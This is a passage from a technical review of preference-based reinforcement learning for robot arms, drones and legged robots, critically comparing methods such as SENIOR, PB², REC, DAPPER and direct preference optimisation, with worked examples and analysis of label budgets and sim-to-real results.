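Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to choose better pairs of clips to compare. Picking pairs on which the reward models disagree can turn up clips in which the arm hardly moves. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by choosing pairs in two steps. It first draws random pairs from the buffer and keeps the 30 per cent in which the hand moves most. From these, it picks the pairs whose two clips differ most in their main direction of movement, since a person should find it easier to compare a sideways movement with a downward one than two nearly identical reaches.

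The program finds each main direction with principal component analysis, which fits a line through the hand's positions. The line doesn't show which way the hand moved, so this measure can't reliably distinguish a hand approaching the handle from one moving away along the same path, even though a person may find that comparison the easiest to make.

SENIOR also changes how the arm explores. It adds a bonus for hand positions that are common in the preference data but that the arm has rarely visited:

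bonus ∝ (density in the preference data) / (density in recent experience)

The bonus shrinks over time so that the learned reward eventually dominates. Unlike PEBBLE's initial exploration, the bonus draws the arm towards places that have already appeared in questions. A picture of the hand's positions during the door-lock task shows that most of the exploration was soon close to the lock.

Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks involving doors, windows and a handle. A scripted labeller gave 250 answers on four tasks and 1,000 on the other two. After a million steps, PEBBLE succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts on average, and adding SENIOR raised this to 86 per cent. Adding SENIOR to MRN raised the average from 54 to 97 per cent. MRN is a 2022 method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting value estimates agree with the labels.

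The researchers treat training on the true reward as the upper limit. They don't report its success rate, but it can't exceed 100 per cent, so their method falls short of it by at most 3 percentage points on average. That is a strong result for 250 to 1,000 labels. However, they tuned the exploration bonus and reported the best setting, which is possible only when a program can measure success. Without such a measure, someone would have to watch the arm and judge which setting worked best.

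### Keeping the questions relevant without narrowing them

A buffer that keeps all of the arm's past behaviour includes clips of things the arm no longer does. In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that asking the labeller about these clips wastes answers. Their method, PoLiCER, prefers clips whose actions the current policy would be likely to take. If the arm now reaches the handle reliably but pulls it in the wrong direction, the labeller will mostly see different ways of pulling.

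The drawback is that when all the answers concern a narrow range of behaviour, the reward model can overfit to them and overestimate how good that behaviour is. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, then learns the same overestimate. PEBBLE's re-scoring can't solve this on its own, because it replaces the stored rewards but leaves a critic that has already learned from the old ones. PoLiCER uses the critic's outputs to decide when to reset both networks and let them learn again. Heo and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on walking and manipulation tasks.

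An earlier method called QPA selects comparisons only from recent experience, which keeps them relevant but doesn't always improve performance. In tests by Ni and colleagues, QPA succeeded at locking a door 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for PEBBLE. At closing a window, it succeeded only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for PEBBLE. The window result is consistent with Heo and colleagues' diagnosis of overfitting, although the tests don't show whether that was the cause.

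*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method in which the agent explores situations just outside those its policy usually reaches. The comparisons include both familiar and unfamiliar clips.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) trains three policies at once. One, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus for reaching situations from which a separate network can guess which policy produced them. They get this bonus only while their learned reward is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's, so they can't earn it by doing something distinctive but useless. *PB²* also suspends the bonus after each update of the reward model so that all three policies can first adapt to the new reward. The labeller then compares clips from different policies, which should be easier to tell apart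 than two clips from the same one.

The scripted labeller in these experiments answered at random when the two clips' true total rewards were close, such as 100 and 91 with a threshold of 10 per cent. At that threshold, PB² scored about 750 on a walking task with a maximum of 1,000, while QPA scored about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. When the labeller made no errors, PB² and QPA performed about equally well. PB²'s advantage therefore seems to come mainly from avoiding questions that are hard to answer.

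PB² also did well in a simulated maze with only 20 labels, scoring 146 compared with 111 for QPA, but with eight labels it scored lower than all its competitors. Driss and colleagues also tried giving each policy its own reward model from an ensemble instead of a bonus for being different. This worked no better than QPA, because the reward models were too similar. The researchers tested only walking and navigation. Clips that are clearly different ought to help with arms too, but if all three policies failed to reach the drawer, the labeller would still have nothing useful to compare.

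### Correcting a rough reward

Engineers may be unable to write a good reward for opening a door and still know that the hand has to reach the handle. PEBBLE makes no use of this knowledge. Cao and colleagues put it into a *prior reward* r⁰, and used comparisons to learn only a correction r′:

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

Here s is the situation and a is the action. The correction is a neural network with an output between −1 and 1. The preference loss applies to the sum of the prior and the correction, so the network only has to learn to correct the prior's errors. Because the prior guides the arm to the object from the start, the first useful comparisons come much sooner.

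The researchers tried three sources for the prior. One was a simple formula that penalises the distance from hand to object and from object to goal. The second was reward code that GPT-5 wrote from the simulator's source code and a description of the task, without access to the true reward. The third was a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations. In the four standard Meta-World tasks, a scripted labeller gave 50 answers every 5,000 steps, for a total of 5,000 answers over 500,000 steps. All three priors led to faster learning and higher success rates than PEBBLE alone, and the GPT-5 prior did best.

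In tests on unlocking a door and pressing a button, arms trained on a prior alone reached at most 60 per cent success, while those trained on a prior with learned corrections reached 100 per cent. With corrections, arms eventually reached 100 per cent even when the prior's sign was reversed, so that it penalised them for getting closer. The distances involved are mostly well under a metre, so a correction of up to 1 can outweigh the prior. The network also receives the prior as an input and can learn that lower values go with preferred clips.

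The difference grew with less feedback. When the labeller gave only 500 answers in total, five per round instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 per cent. The method stayed at 85 per cent or higher with the formula or the GPT-5 code, but struggled with the prior from demonstrations. It needs fewer comparisons partly because the engineer has already given the robot information it would otherwise have had to learn from the first few hundred. For most arm tasks, this seems well worth the effort, since writing down a distance takes a few minutes.

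### From simulation to real arms

Ni and colleagues changed the simulated tasks to match their real setup with a UR5 arm and trained new policies in simulation. For each method, they chose the best policy from several training runs and tried it 20 times on the real arm without further training. The table gives success rates for PEBBLE and for SENIOR combined with MRN.

| Task | PEBBLE in simulation | PEBBLE on the arm | SENIOR in simulation | SENIOR on the arm |
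|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 95% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Close a door | 95% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a box | 80% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Close a box | 50% | 10% | 100% | 60% |

Success in simulation did not reliably predict success on the real arm. QPA opened a door in every simulated attempt but in only 30 per cent of real ones. Ni and colleagues attribute SENIOR's better results to greater tolerance of noise in the real measurements. But they tested only one policy per method, and another training run might have produced a policy that transferred better or worse. Twenty attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 12 successes, as in closing the box, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent.

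Cao and colleagues tested five policies per method on a real Franka Panda arm, with 20 attempts for each policy. The tasks were reaching a target, pushing a block, and picking up a block and carrying it to a target. After 800,000 steps of simulated training, PEBBLE succeeded in 90 per cent of real attempts at pushing, and the method with a prior in 95 per cent. On the picking task, the rates were 0 and 95 per cent. The prior was one line of code that computed the distance from the hand to the block. This result is the clearest evidence that the main obstacle is getting the hand to the object.

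All the labels for these Franka policies came from the true task reward, 50 every 5,000 steps. That adds up to 8,000 labels by step 800,000, which would take a person 7 to 11 hours to give. So the experiments show that the policies can run on a real arm, but not that people could have taught them. Both studies also attached printed markers to the objects so that cameras could locate them precisely, and an arm in someone's kitchen couldn't rely on such markers.

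### Whether the savings hold when a person answers

Label counts are easier to judge as working time, so the table below converts them, again assuming 3 to 5 seconds per answer. The tasks and success rates differ between methods, so the table can't be used to rank them.

| Method and task | Answers | Who answered | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, opening a drawer | 25,000 | Program | 21–35 hours |
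| SURF, sweeping a puck into a hole | 5,000 | Program | 4–7 hours |
| Few-shot learning, at a twentieth of 50,000 | 2,500 | Program | 2–3.5 hours |
| Residual rewards, smallest rounds | 500 | Program | 25–42 minutes |
| SENIOR, four of the six tasks | 250 | Program | 13–21 minutes |
| Residual rewards, opening a window | 400 | Volunteers | 20–33 minutes |

The shortest times would be quite practical if people's answers were as informative as the scripted labeller's, but early in training they probably aren't. In the button task, the hidden reward rises as the hand approaches the button, so the scripted labeller can prefer a clip in which the hand ends up a millimetre closer. Its answer reveals the direction of the button, whereas a person would see an arm waving in the air in both clips and could only guess. This advantage applies to every method tested with a scripted labeller, but it matters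 most for those that start without a prior or earlier tasks to learn from.

People also make mistakes, and a small set of labels has fewer correct answers to outweigh them. Cao and colleagues had the scripted labeller give wrong answers while an arm learned to press a button. They used MRN as the baseline. An arm trained on the true reward succeeded 100 per cent of the time.

| Reward | Success with 10% wrong answers | Success with 15% wrong answers |
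|---|---|---|
| MRN alone | 16% | 2% |
| With the distance formula | 99% | 46% |
| With the GPT-5 code | 91% | 49% |
| With the reward from demonstrations | 47% | 29% |

Ten per cent is a realistic error rate, at the upper end of what Ibarz and colleagues found among their Atari contractors. A good prior protected almost completely against wrong answers at that rate, but not at 15 per cent. Ni and colleagues also found that SENIOR's method of choosing questions did markedly worse when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong.

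SENIOR and PB² might reduce such errors, because both aim to show clips that differ visibly. Their advantage over other methods could therefore be larger with people than with a program that labels similar clips as easily as different ones, but neither study used human labellers. A simple experiment could test this by giving the same people pairs chosen by SENIOR and pairs chosen at random, in shuffled order, and measuring how long they take and how often they give the same answer when a pair is repeated.

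Hejna and Sadigh report that few-shot learning reduced the number of questions enough to train robot policies from human users' answers, which earlier work on manipulation had not managed. They also demonstrated the method on a real Franka Panda arm.

In the human experiment by Cao and colleagues, five volunteers compared clips of a simulated arm opening a window. With a budget of 400 answers, the arm learned faster and succeeded more often with a simple prior than with PEBBLE alone, which supports the claim that a prior saves human effort. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward above the animation. The researchers intended it only as a rough reference, but an unsure volunteer could pick the clip with the larger number, which makes the test much closer to one with a scripted labeller.

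The time spent answering also doesn't include the waiting between rounds of questions. The volunteers gave their 400 answers in 20 rounds, with 10,000 steps of robot practice between rounds. SENIOR's 250 answers on the door-lock task came in 50 rounds of five. Each of those rounds takes a person less than half a minute, but someone has to be there 50 times during training. Larger, less frequent rounds would be more convenient. PEBBLE did much worse when Cao and colleagues made the rounds four times less frequent, but with the distance formula or the GPT-5 code as a prior, the success rate stayed at 85 per cent or higher.

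## Legged robots and drones: trained in simulation, run on hardware

A robot arm that fails to open a drawer can usually try again, but a drone that fails halfway through a loop hits the floor at speed. Researchers therefore train drones and legged robots in a simulator. A person compares clips rendered by the simulator, and only the finished policy runs on the real machine, where it stops learning. Tucker and colleagues instead tuned AMBER-3M's gait on the real robot, which had to try every gait that the operator judged.

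Engineers were already training legged robots in simulation with hand-written rewards, then running the resulting policies on hardware. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains that deep reinforcement learning needs a great deal of trial and error, but running the finished network takes very little computation. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once. *HuMam* (2025) cites work that produced policies for flat and moderately rough ground in minutes.

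A simulator never matches the machine exactly, so a policy may come to depend on friction or motor behaviour that the real robot doesn't have. To reduce this problem, engineers use *domain randomisation*, which varies such properties during training so that the policy has to cope with the whole range. They also measure how the real motors respond and build that into the simulator. According to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), policies trained with both techniques can transfer to the robot without further training. But training them often still requires extensive reward shaping, which preference comparisons might replace.

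### Teaching a drone to loop

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a four-rotor drone to fly continuous powerloops, vertical circles in which the drone is upside down at the top. The policy receives the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation, and its own previous command. It sets the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate about each axis 50 times a second. The real drone weighs 220 grams, and its rotors can produce 6.5 times that weight in thrust.

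The researchers also wrote a reward by hand:

reward = 0.5 × speed around the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − small penalties for jittery commands

Speed counts only up to a maximum. This formula trained a policy for comparison and also served as the simulated labeller.

Training took 30 million steps across 50 simulated drones. At 50 steps a second, that is about a week of combined flight time. Training began with the same exploration reward as PEBBLE, so that the first clips would show more than a drone falling to the ground. Each clip lasted 1.25 seconds. The program paired some clips at random and chose other pairs because its reward networks' predictions about them differed.

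### A reward model that includes its own uncertainty

Merk and colleagues call their method Reward Ensemble under Confidence, or REC. It uses five reward networks for the drone. Christiano and colleagues used the disagreement within their ensemble only to choose which questions to ask. REC also uses it to calculate the preference probability and the policy's reward.

At each step, the program takes the average of the five predictions and their standard deviation. It treats the step's reward as a normal distribution with that average and spread, then adds up the steps to get a distribution for the whole clip. If m is the clip's expected total and s its spread,

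P(A over B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, the same S-shaped curve that CoSpar uses. The formula gives the probability that a random draw from A's distribution is higher than one from B's.

If clip A has an expected total reward of 2.0 and clip B has 1.0, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, however much the networks disagree. In REC, the chance also depends on the spread of the networks' predictions. A clip of 1.25 seconds has about 62 steps. If the spread at each step is 0.05, the clip's total has a spread of 0.05 × √62 = 0.39, and A's chance is 96 per cent. If the networks disagree five times as much, A's chance drops to 64 per cent. If the person then picks clip B, the loss is 3.3 with the smaller spread and 1.0 with the larger one.

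The square root comes from assuming that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful. A network that predicts too high a reward for flying upside down will do so for many steps in a row. If all 62 steps shared the same error, the total's spread would be 62 × 0.05 = 3.1, nearly eight times as large. REC therefore probably underestimates its uncertainty about whole clips.

Another danger is that the five networks converge on the same predictions. The spread then falls to zero, and the formula treats even a tiny lead as certain. Merk and colleagues describe this as a return to the Bradley-Terry model, but that model would give a tiny lead roughly even odds. To keep the networks from converging, they add a penalty to the loss when the average spread moves away from 0.05.

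The policy also receives an *exploration bonus*. At each step, the program draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the current spread of the networks' predictions, then adds its absolute value to the average prediction. The bonus averages about 0.8 times the spread, so it is about 0.04 when the spread is 0.05 and 0.2 when the spread is 0.25. This makes the drone more likely to try manoeuvres for which the networks' predictions differ, where new labels should be most useful.

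Finally, before each refit, the program tests every network on the newest labels and resets the worst one to random weights. The test is fair because no network has trained on those labels yet. The reset removes a network that has gone wrong and keeps the five from becoming too similar.

### Results with simulated labels

Merk and colleagues added these parts one at a time, using 1,000 simulated labels. They also tested the parts on a standard task in which a simulated two-legged figure walks. The table gives the best score reached during training, as measured by each task's hand-written reward. Scores are averaged over three runs and shown with the standard deviation between runs.

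| Training method | Drone | Walking figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Standard preference method | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| With the Gaussian probability | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| With resetting as well (full REC) | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the drone task, REC reached 88.4 per cent of the score obtained with the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2 per cent for the standard method. This is weak evidence, because there were only three runs and their scores varied widely. The difference in score is about 144 points, only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Merk and colleagues report that drones often got no further than an initial half-flip, so an average over three runs may mostly reflect in how many of them the drone happened to discover the full loop.

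Merk and colleagues credit the Gaussian probability and the exploration bonus with the largest individual gains on both tasks. The drone results contradict this for the bonus, which lowered the score from 281 to 154, below that of the standard method. Adding resetting then raised it to 382. One possible explanation is that, without resetting, a single bad network causes much of the disagreement, so the bonus rewards the drone for behavior that the network misjudges. The researchers didn't test resetting without the bonus, so the bonus may not help the drone.

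### One person and 1,000 labels

One person then trained a drone with REC, judging clips rendered by the simulator. The person saw 1,064 pairs and answered "I can't tell" for 64, which the program replaced. Of the remaining 1,000 labels, 76 were ties. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. If each answer took 3 to 5 seconds, as it did for the 2017 contractors, all the answers would have taken 53 to 89 minutes, so the person probably spent most of the session waiting.

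The resulting policy flew powerloops in simulation and, without further training, on the real drone. The policies trained with the hand-written reward, the standard preference method, and REC with simulated labels did the same. The transfer therefore depended more on the simulator than on how the reward was learned. PEBBLE's door-opening arm, by contrast, succeeded only about half as often on hardware as in simulation. The drone's simulator included data-based corrections for thrust, and a drone in flight doesn't have to touch anything. However, Merk and colleagues don't report how many real flights they attempted or how many failed.

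They also used human labels to teach a new manoeuvre, a vertical figure-eight, without changing any of the method's settings. The figure-eight is the study's best evidence that comparisons are useful, because nobody had written a reward for it. This policy also flew on the real drone. The paper includes a photograph of the flight but no success rate.

Merk and colleagues conclude that people without expertise could specify new manoeuvres this way. The experiment doesn't test that, because the person who gave the powerloop labels had also designed the hand-written reward. That person also chose which version of the policy to fly, in place of automatic selection by score.

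### What 60.7 per cent agreement means

The researchers checked how often the hand-written reward gave a higher total to the clip that the person preferred. Excluding ties, it did so in 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers argue that this reward misses qualities such as smoothness, timing and visual impression.

The same person wrote the formula and then contradicted it in four out of ten pairs, so lack of familiarity with the task can't explain the disagreement. A policy could score higher on this formula and look worse to the person who wrote it, which also casts doubt on the 88.4 per cent figure, since that figure measures how well REC recovered the formula.

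Agreement could be low even if the formula is good, because the formula always picks a winner, even when one clip leads by only a thousandth of a point. If the person had a clear view on about 21 per cent of the pairs, always agreed with the formula there, and guessed on the rest, the agreement rate would also be 60.7 per cent. The person probably didn't guess that often, since they could have declared a tie or said "I can't tell". But people often choose when they are unsure, and the program picked some pairs because they were hard for its networks. Agreement might be higher on randomly chosen pairs.

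The person's consistency is also unknown. Showing them some pairs twice would have revealed how often they gave the same answer. If they did so only 70 per cent of the time, even a formula that always predicted their usual answer for each pair would have matched at most about 82 per cent of the labels. Merk and colleagues leave a study with several independent labellers to future work.

The policy trained on the hand-written reward also flew the powerloop, so that reward was good enough to teach the manoeuvre. It is still unclear whether training on comparisons produced a better powerloop. Independent viewers could judge this by comparing videos of the real flights without knowing how each drone was trained. The agreement rate doesn't show which flights were better, because it covers only short clips from training.

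### Comparing policies that people can tell apart

The person in the drone study gave a tie or no answer for 13 per cent of the pairs. This problem can be much worse for walking robots. The usual training loop improves a single policy a little at a time, so most of its clips show nearly the same walk. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) instead train a new policy from random weights after every update of the reward model. They keep the old policies, and each question compares the newest policy with an earlier one.

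A second network, the *discriminator*, learns from the "can't decide" answers to predict whether a person will be able to choose between two policies. The program uses it to select pairs, and also includes it in the reward for the next policy:

reward = 0.4 × learned preference reward + 0.6 × predicted ease of choosing

DAPPER learns to avoid pairs of policies that are easy to tell apart but hard to choose between. For example, a robot that walks 10 cm too high is easy to distinguish from one that walks 10 cm too low, but someone who wants the height in between has no reason to prefer either. PB², by contrast, rewards policies for being distinctive. When Kadokawa and colleagues instead maximised the distance between policies, the robot explored too widely and was slower to settle on the desired behaviour.

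The main experiments used a simulated labeller with a target posture or gait. It chose the policy closer to the target, or answered "can't decide" if the two policies' distances from the target differed by less than a threshold. To set the threshold realistically, the researchers had five people answer the same 105 questions. Each question showed a reference video and two simulated robots, and participants chose the robot whose body height and tilt were closer to the reference. They took about 7 seconds per answer.

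When the two robots were almost equally far from the target, people couldn't decide on about 60 per cent of the questions. Everyone could always decide when the difference was above 0.4 on a scale that combines height and tilt. The researchers therefore tested thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A robot with the right posture differs by 0.28 from one that stands 8 cm too high and tilts by 4 degrees, so the labeller couldn't choose between them at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4.

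DAPPER needed about a tenth as many questions as earlier methods, although it still needed hundreds. At the highest threshold, methods that compared clips from a single policy failed to reach the target within 2,000 questions. Removing the reward for being easy to judge more than tripled the number of questions DAPPER needed. Its advantage shrank when the labeller could distinguish even very similar clips. Some advantage remained because a policy trained from scratch can also change more between rounds.

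Each round of ten questions took 13 to 14 minutes, nearly all of it spent training the new policy. A person answering 300 questions would thus spend 35 minutes on them, spread over almost seven hours. Kadokawa and colleagues found that DAPPER was still about twice as fast overall as the fastest version of the standard method, which needed many more rounds.

They then trained a crawling gait with domain randomisation and ran it on a real ANYmal, a four-legged robot, without further tuning. The reward model was able to use exact measurements from the simulator, such as body height and the timing of each foot's contact with the ground, because only the policy runs on the robot.

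However, the simulated labeller had supplied all the preferences for this gait. The five people only helped to set the labeller's threshold, and they judged similarity to a video instead of giving their own preferences. The reward also depended on at most six hand-picked features, so it could omit something relevant, as in the driving studies. Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that the features may miss smoothness, energy efficiency or style.

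### Ranking four styles of walking

Answering hundreds of questions is too much work for someone who just wants a robot dog to look playful. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, reduced the task to ranking four examples. They first trained a single policy in simulation to walk in many ways. Five numbers control how it walks: the desired speed, the body pitch, and one number for each of three gaits (trotting, pacing and bounding). Learning a preference then means finding the right five numbers, without training the policy further.

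The user describes a style in words. GPT-4, given examples of settings paired with descriptions, proposes several candidates. For "happy", it suggests trotting and bounding at various speeds and pitches. The user watches the candidates and ranks them, and an algorithm fits the five numbers to the ranking with the Bradley-Terry model.

A ranking of four candidates contains six pairwise comparisons. Clark and colleagues get many more by assuming that if one run is better than another, every short piece of the better run is better than every piece of the other. With 50 pieces per run, six comparisons become 15,000. The extra comparisons make the fit easier but add no information about the user. There are only 24 ways to rank four candidates, so the ranking carries at most 4.6 bits, and most of the information has to come from GPT-4's proposals.

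The researchers first tested the method with five styles (happy, sad, scared, angry and excited). An expert had chosen the correct settings for each style, and a program did the ranking. The mean squared error in the settings was 0.223, compared with 0.455 when the candidates were random and 0.821 when GPT-4 chose the settings without any ranking.

Eleven people who hadn't helped train the styles then watched videos of the results. They preferred the language-guided version in 76 per cent of comparisons and rated its match to the intended style at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for random candidates and 4.3 for GPT-4 alone.

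In a second study, five people each described two styles of their own, such as nervous or playful, and ranked the candidates themselves. The session took about 20 minutes, including the competing methods. Participants again preferred the language-guided version, in 23 of 30 comparisons (77 per cent). Its average rating was 5.5, compared with 4.0 for random candidates, 3.9 for GPT-4 alone, and 4.2 when users could correct GPT-4 in words. The sample is tiny, but in this study the people who gave the preferences also judged the results. The study supports the idea that users can recognise a style more precisely than they can describe it.

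A set of only four random candidates is a weak baseline. Clark and colleagues left out methods that choose each question from earlier answers, because those methods have little information to use after so few answers. They ran their policies on Pupper v3, a small four-legged robot, but the ratings don't show how much of each style carried over from simulation to the robot.

The method is fast because the user only chooses among ways of walking that the policy has already learned, as an exoskeleton wearer does with a gait library. The restriction also makes it safer, since an odd ranking can't make the robot attempt a movement it wasn't trained on. But a user who thinks playful movement includes a pause and a sudden jump can't get that from a single setting of speed, pitch and gait. Clark and colleagues list such sequences as future work. ICPL, in which a language model writes new reward code,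 is more flexible but has to train a policy for each proposal.

### What a viewer cannot see

Viewers can judge the shape and smoothness of a loop from a rendered video of the drone's flight. But Merk and colleagues point out that viewers can't directly perceive rotation rates, thrust commands or energy use, so the flight they prefer may be inefficient. How good the flight looks also depends on the camera angle. The clips also lack sound, and sound helped the operator of the walking robot AMBER-3M reject gaits with harsh noises.

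Two walks by a legged robot may look identical even though the motors in one produce twice the torque. Heat in an electric motor's windings rises roughly with the square of the torque, so those motors would heat up about four times as fast. A person comparing clips of the two walks would have no basis for choosing between them, so the reward model would learn nothing about the difference. Christiano and colleagues could remove the penalty for large motor forces because their robots existed only in simulation and their motors could not overheat.

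Hand-written rewards usually include such terms. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for the four-legged Unitree Go2 that penalises torque, joint acceleration, joints pushed past their limits, and abrupt changes in commands. The torque penalty is 0.00001 times the sum of the squared torques. The robot loses 0.048 points per step if each of its 12 joints produces 20 newton metres, and 0.192 if each produces 40. Perfect speed tracking earns 1 point, so the penalty matters mainly when two walks are otherwise about equally good.

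Engineers can add such penalties to the learned reward. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier system, LAPP, that combines a reward learned from a language model's preferences with carefully engineered rewards. But somebody again has to decide how to weigh torque against good walking, and the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary. If the reward model's outputs double after a new round of labels, the torque penalty counts for half as much relative to the learned reward, unless the program rescales the outputs.

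A limit in physical units avoids this problem. Kadokawa and colleagues require the robot to walk forward at 1 metre per second, give or take 0.2, without drifting sideways, turning or colliding with anything. The robot may violate each requirement in at most 10 of the 128 steps in a run. The training algorithm enforces the limits separately from the preferences, so the person only has to judge style. The clips are also easier to compare when both robots walk at about the same speed. The researchers didn't set a torque limit, but an engineer could add one in the same way.

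Energy use can also remain a separate goal with an adjustable weight. *PROMO* (2026) trains a single Unitree Go2 policy that responds to different weights on speed tracking, stability and efficiency. Changing the weights changed the real robot's measured behaviour. *PCHC* (2026) does something similar for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Both papers call these weights preferences, but the user sets them directly instead of comparing clips.

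Labellers could also see control measurements alongside the video, or several camera angles, as Merk and colleagues suggest. *HumanTracker* (2026) combines measurements of pose, contact, force and velocity to compare how well humanoids follow the same reference movement. Similar measurements could show a labeller that the robot lands too hard in the more graceful of two walks. The labeller would then have to weigh grace against impact, which takes longer than picking the better-looking clip.

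Force matters even more when the robot touches people. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that a learned preference can affect how much force a humanoid applies, so a wrong preference may be a safety problem. Someone comparing videos of a robot helping a patient to stand can see whether the movement looks gentle, but not how hard the robot grips. A limit on grip force should therefore apply regardless of which video the viewer prefers.

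## Adjusting existing robot policies with preferences and corrections

Many robot arms now begin preference training with some skill at the task. Engineers take a pretrained vision-language-action model, the kind of network *Drive My Way* used for driving, and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. The resulting policy might put a plate in the right place most of the time but drop it the last few centimetres. People can usefully compare its attempts from the start, whereas a drone that starts with random commands has to learn to fly before anyone can judge its loops. Preference training then only has to make the better attempts more likely.

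Starting from an existing policy avoids the main difficulty of training an arm from scratch, which is that early clips show it waving in the air. But if that policy never sets a plate down gently, people comparing its attempts will have no gentle placement to prefer. Further training can also damage skills it already has, such as grasping, and a few hundred labels are far too few to teach them again. Many methods therefore keep the new policy close to the old one.

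### Direct preference optimisation for a whole attempt

*Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, changes the policy without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the goal of earning a high total reward R while staying close to a frozen copy of the starting policy, the reference policy π_ref:

maximise: average R(τ) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

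KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies behave identically and grows as they differ. A larger β makes it more costly to move away from the reference. If we could assign any probability we liked to each trajectory τ, the best choice would be

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) × exp(R(τ) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with more reward become more likely, but a trajectory that the reference policy would never produce keeps a probability of zero. Solving for the reward gives

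R(τ) = β log(π*(τ) / π_ref(τ)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. If both attempts start from the same situation with the same instruction, they share the same Z, which cancels out. The probability of a trajectory also includes how the world responds to each action, but that part is the same for both policies and cancels in the ratio. Only the action probabilities remain:

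loss = −log σ( β × [ Σ log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) for the preferred attempt − the same sum for the rejected attempt ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, and the sums run over every action a and situation s in an attempt. The derivation is exact only if the same actions always have the same result. A policy controls how the robot grips a plate but not whether the plate slips, so the loss may credit the actions for good results that were due to luck.

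Suppose a robot has to lift a mug. It first grasps the handle or the rim, then lifts slowly or quickly. A person compares two attempts and prefers the one where the robot grasped the handle and lifted slowly to the one where it grasped the rim and lifted quickly. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both sums are zero. The predicted probability of the person's choice is therefore 0.5, and the loss is 0.693.

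In a simple update, each decision has one adjustable number, its log-odds, and β and the step size are both 1. The log-odds of taking the handle rise by 0.5, because this decision affects both attempts. For each grasp, the log-odds of lifting slowly rise by 0.25.

| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the handle | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Lifts slowly after taking the handle | 0.50 | 0.56 |
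| Lifts quickly after taking the rim | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Whole preferred attempt | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Whole rejected attempt | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The bracket in the loss is now log(0.23 / 0.15) − log(0.26 / 0.35), which is 0.75 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. The predicted chance of the person's choice rises to 0.68, and the loss falls to 0.387. The loss falls even though the rejected attempt is still slightly more likely than the preferred one, because it measures how far the probabilities have moved from the reference.

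With β = 0.1, which one of the robot studies below uses, the bracketed term would have to reach 7.5 to give the same prediction. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further before the loss flattens out.

### Choices as judgements of the actions

Most reward models in the earlier sections assume that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that they prefer the clip with better actions. It measures an action by its *advantage*, which is how much better or worse it is than what the best policy would achieve from the same situation. If actions have predictable results and we ignore discounting, the advantages in a clip add up to

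reward collected + value of the final situation − value of the first situation

The value of a situation is the reward that the best policy would still collect from there.

In a hypothetical task, a robot hand can move 10 cm per step, and after each step it loses a point for every centimetre between it and a drawer handle. In clip A, the hand starts at the handle and drifts 30 cm away in three steps. In clip B, it starts 60 cm away and moves straight towards the handle for three steps, ending 30 cm away as well.

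| | Reward collected | Value at the end | Value at the start | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −60 | −30 | 0 | −90 |
| Clip B | −120 | −30 | −150 | 0 |

A model based on total reward predicts that people will choose clip A, in which every action is wrong, while a model based on advantages predicts that they will choose clip B. Christiano and colleagues encountered the same problem in 2017, when they told labellers to ignore how the agent had reached its starting position.

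If the objective includes a small bonus for varied actions, an action's advantage equals a constant times the logarithm of the action's probability under the best policy. This scaled log probability can therefore replace the advantage in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss resembles that of direct preference optimisation, but it doesn't need a reference policy, and the two clips being compared can start from different situations.

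The researchers tested the method on simulated robot arm tasks, where a program chose between clips by their advantages, so its choices matched the method's assumption by construction. A person who prefers whichever clip ends closer to the goal would violate that assumption.

### Preferred and rejected actions without a human judge

Both losses need pairs of attempts in which one is better than the other. GRAPE, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, ran a vision-language-action policy and ranked its attempts automatically. A vision-language model split the task into stages and helped define what counted as a good attempt at each. GRAPE then applied direct preference optimisation to whole trajectories. Zhang and colleagues reported higher success than imitation alone, both in simulation and on a real arm.

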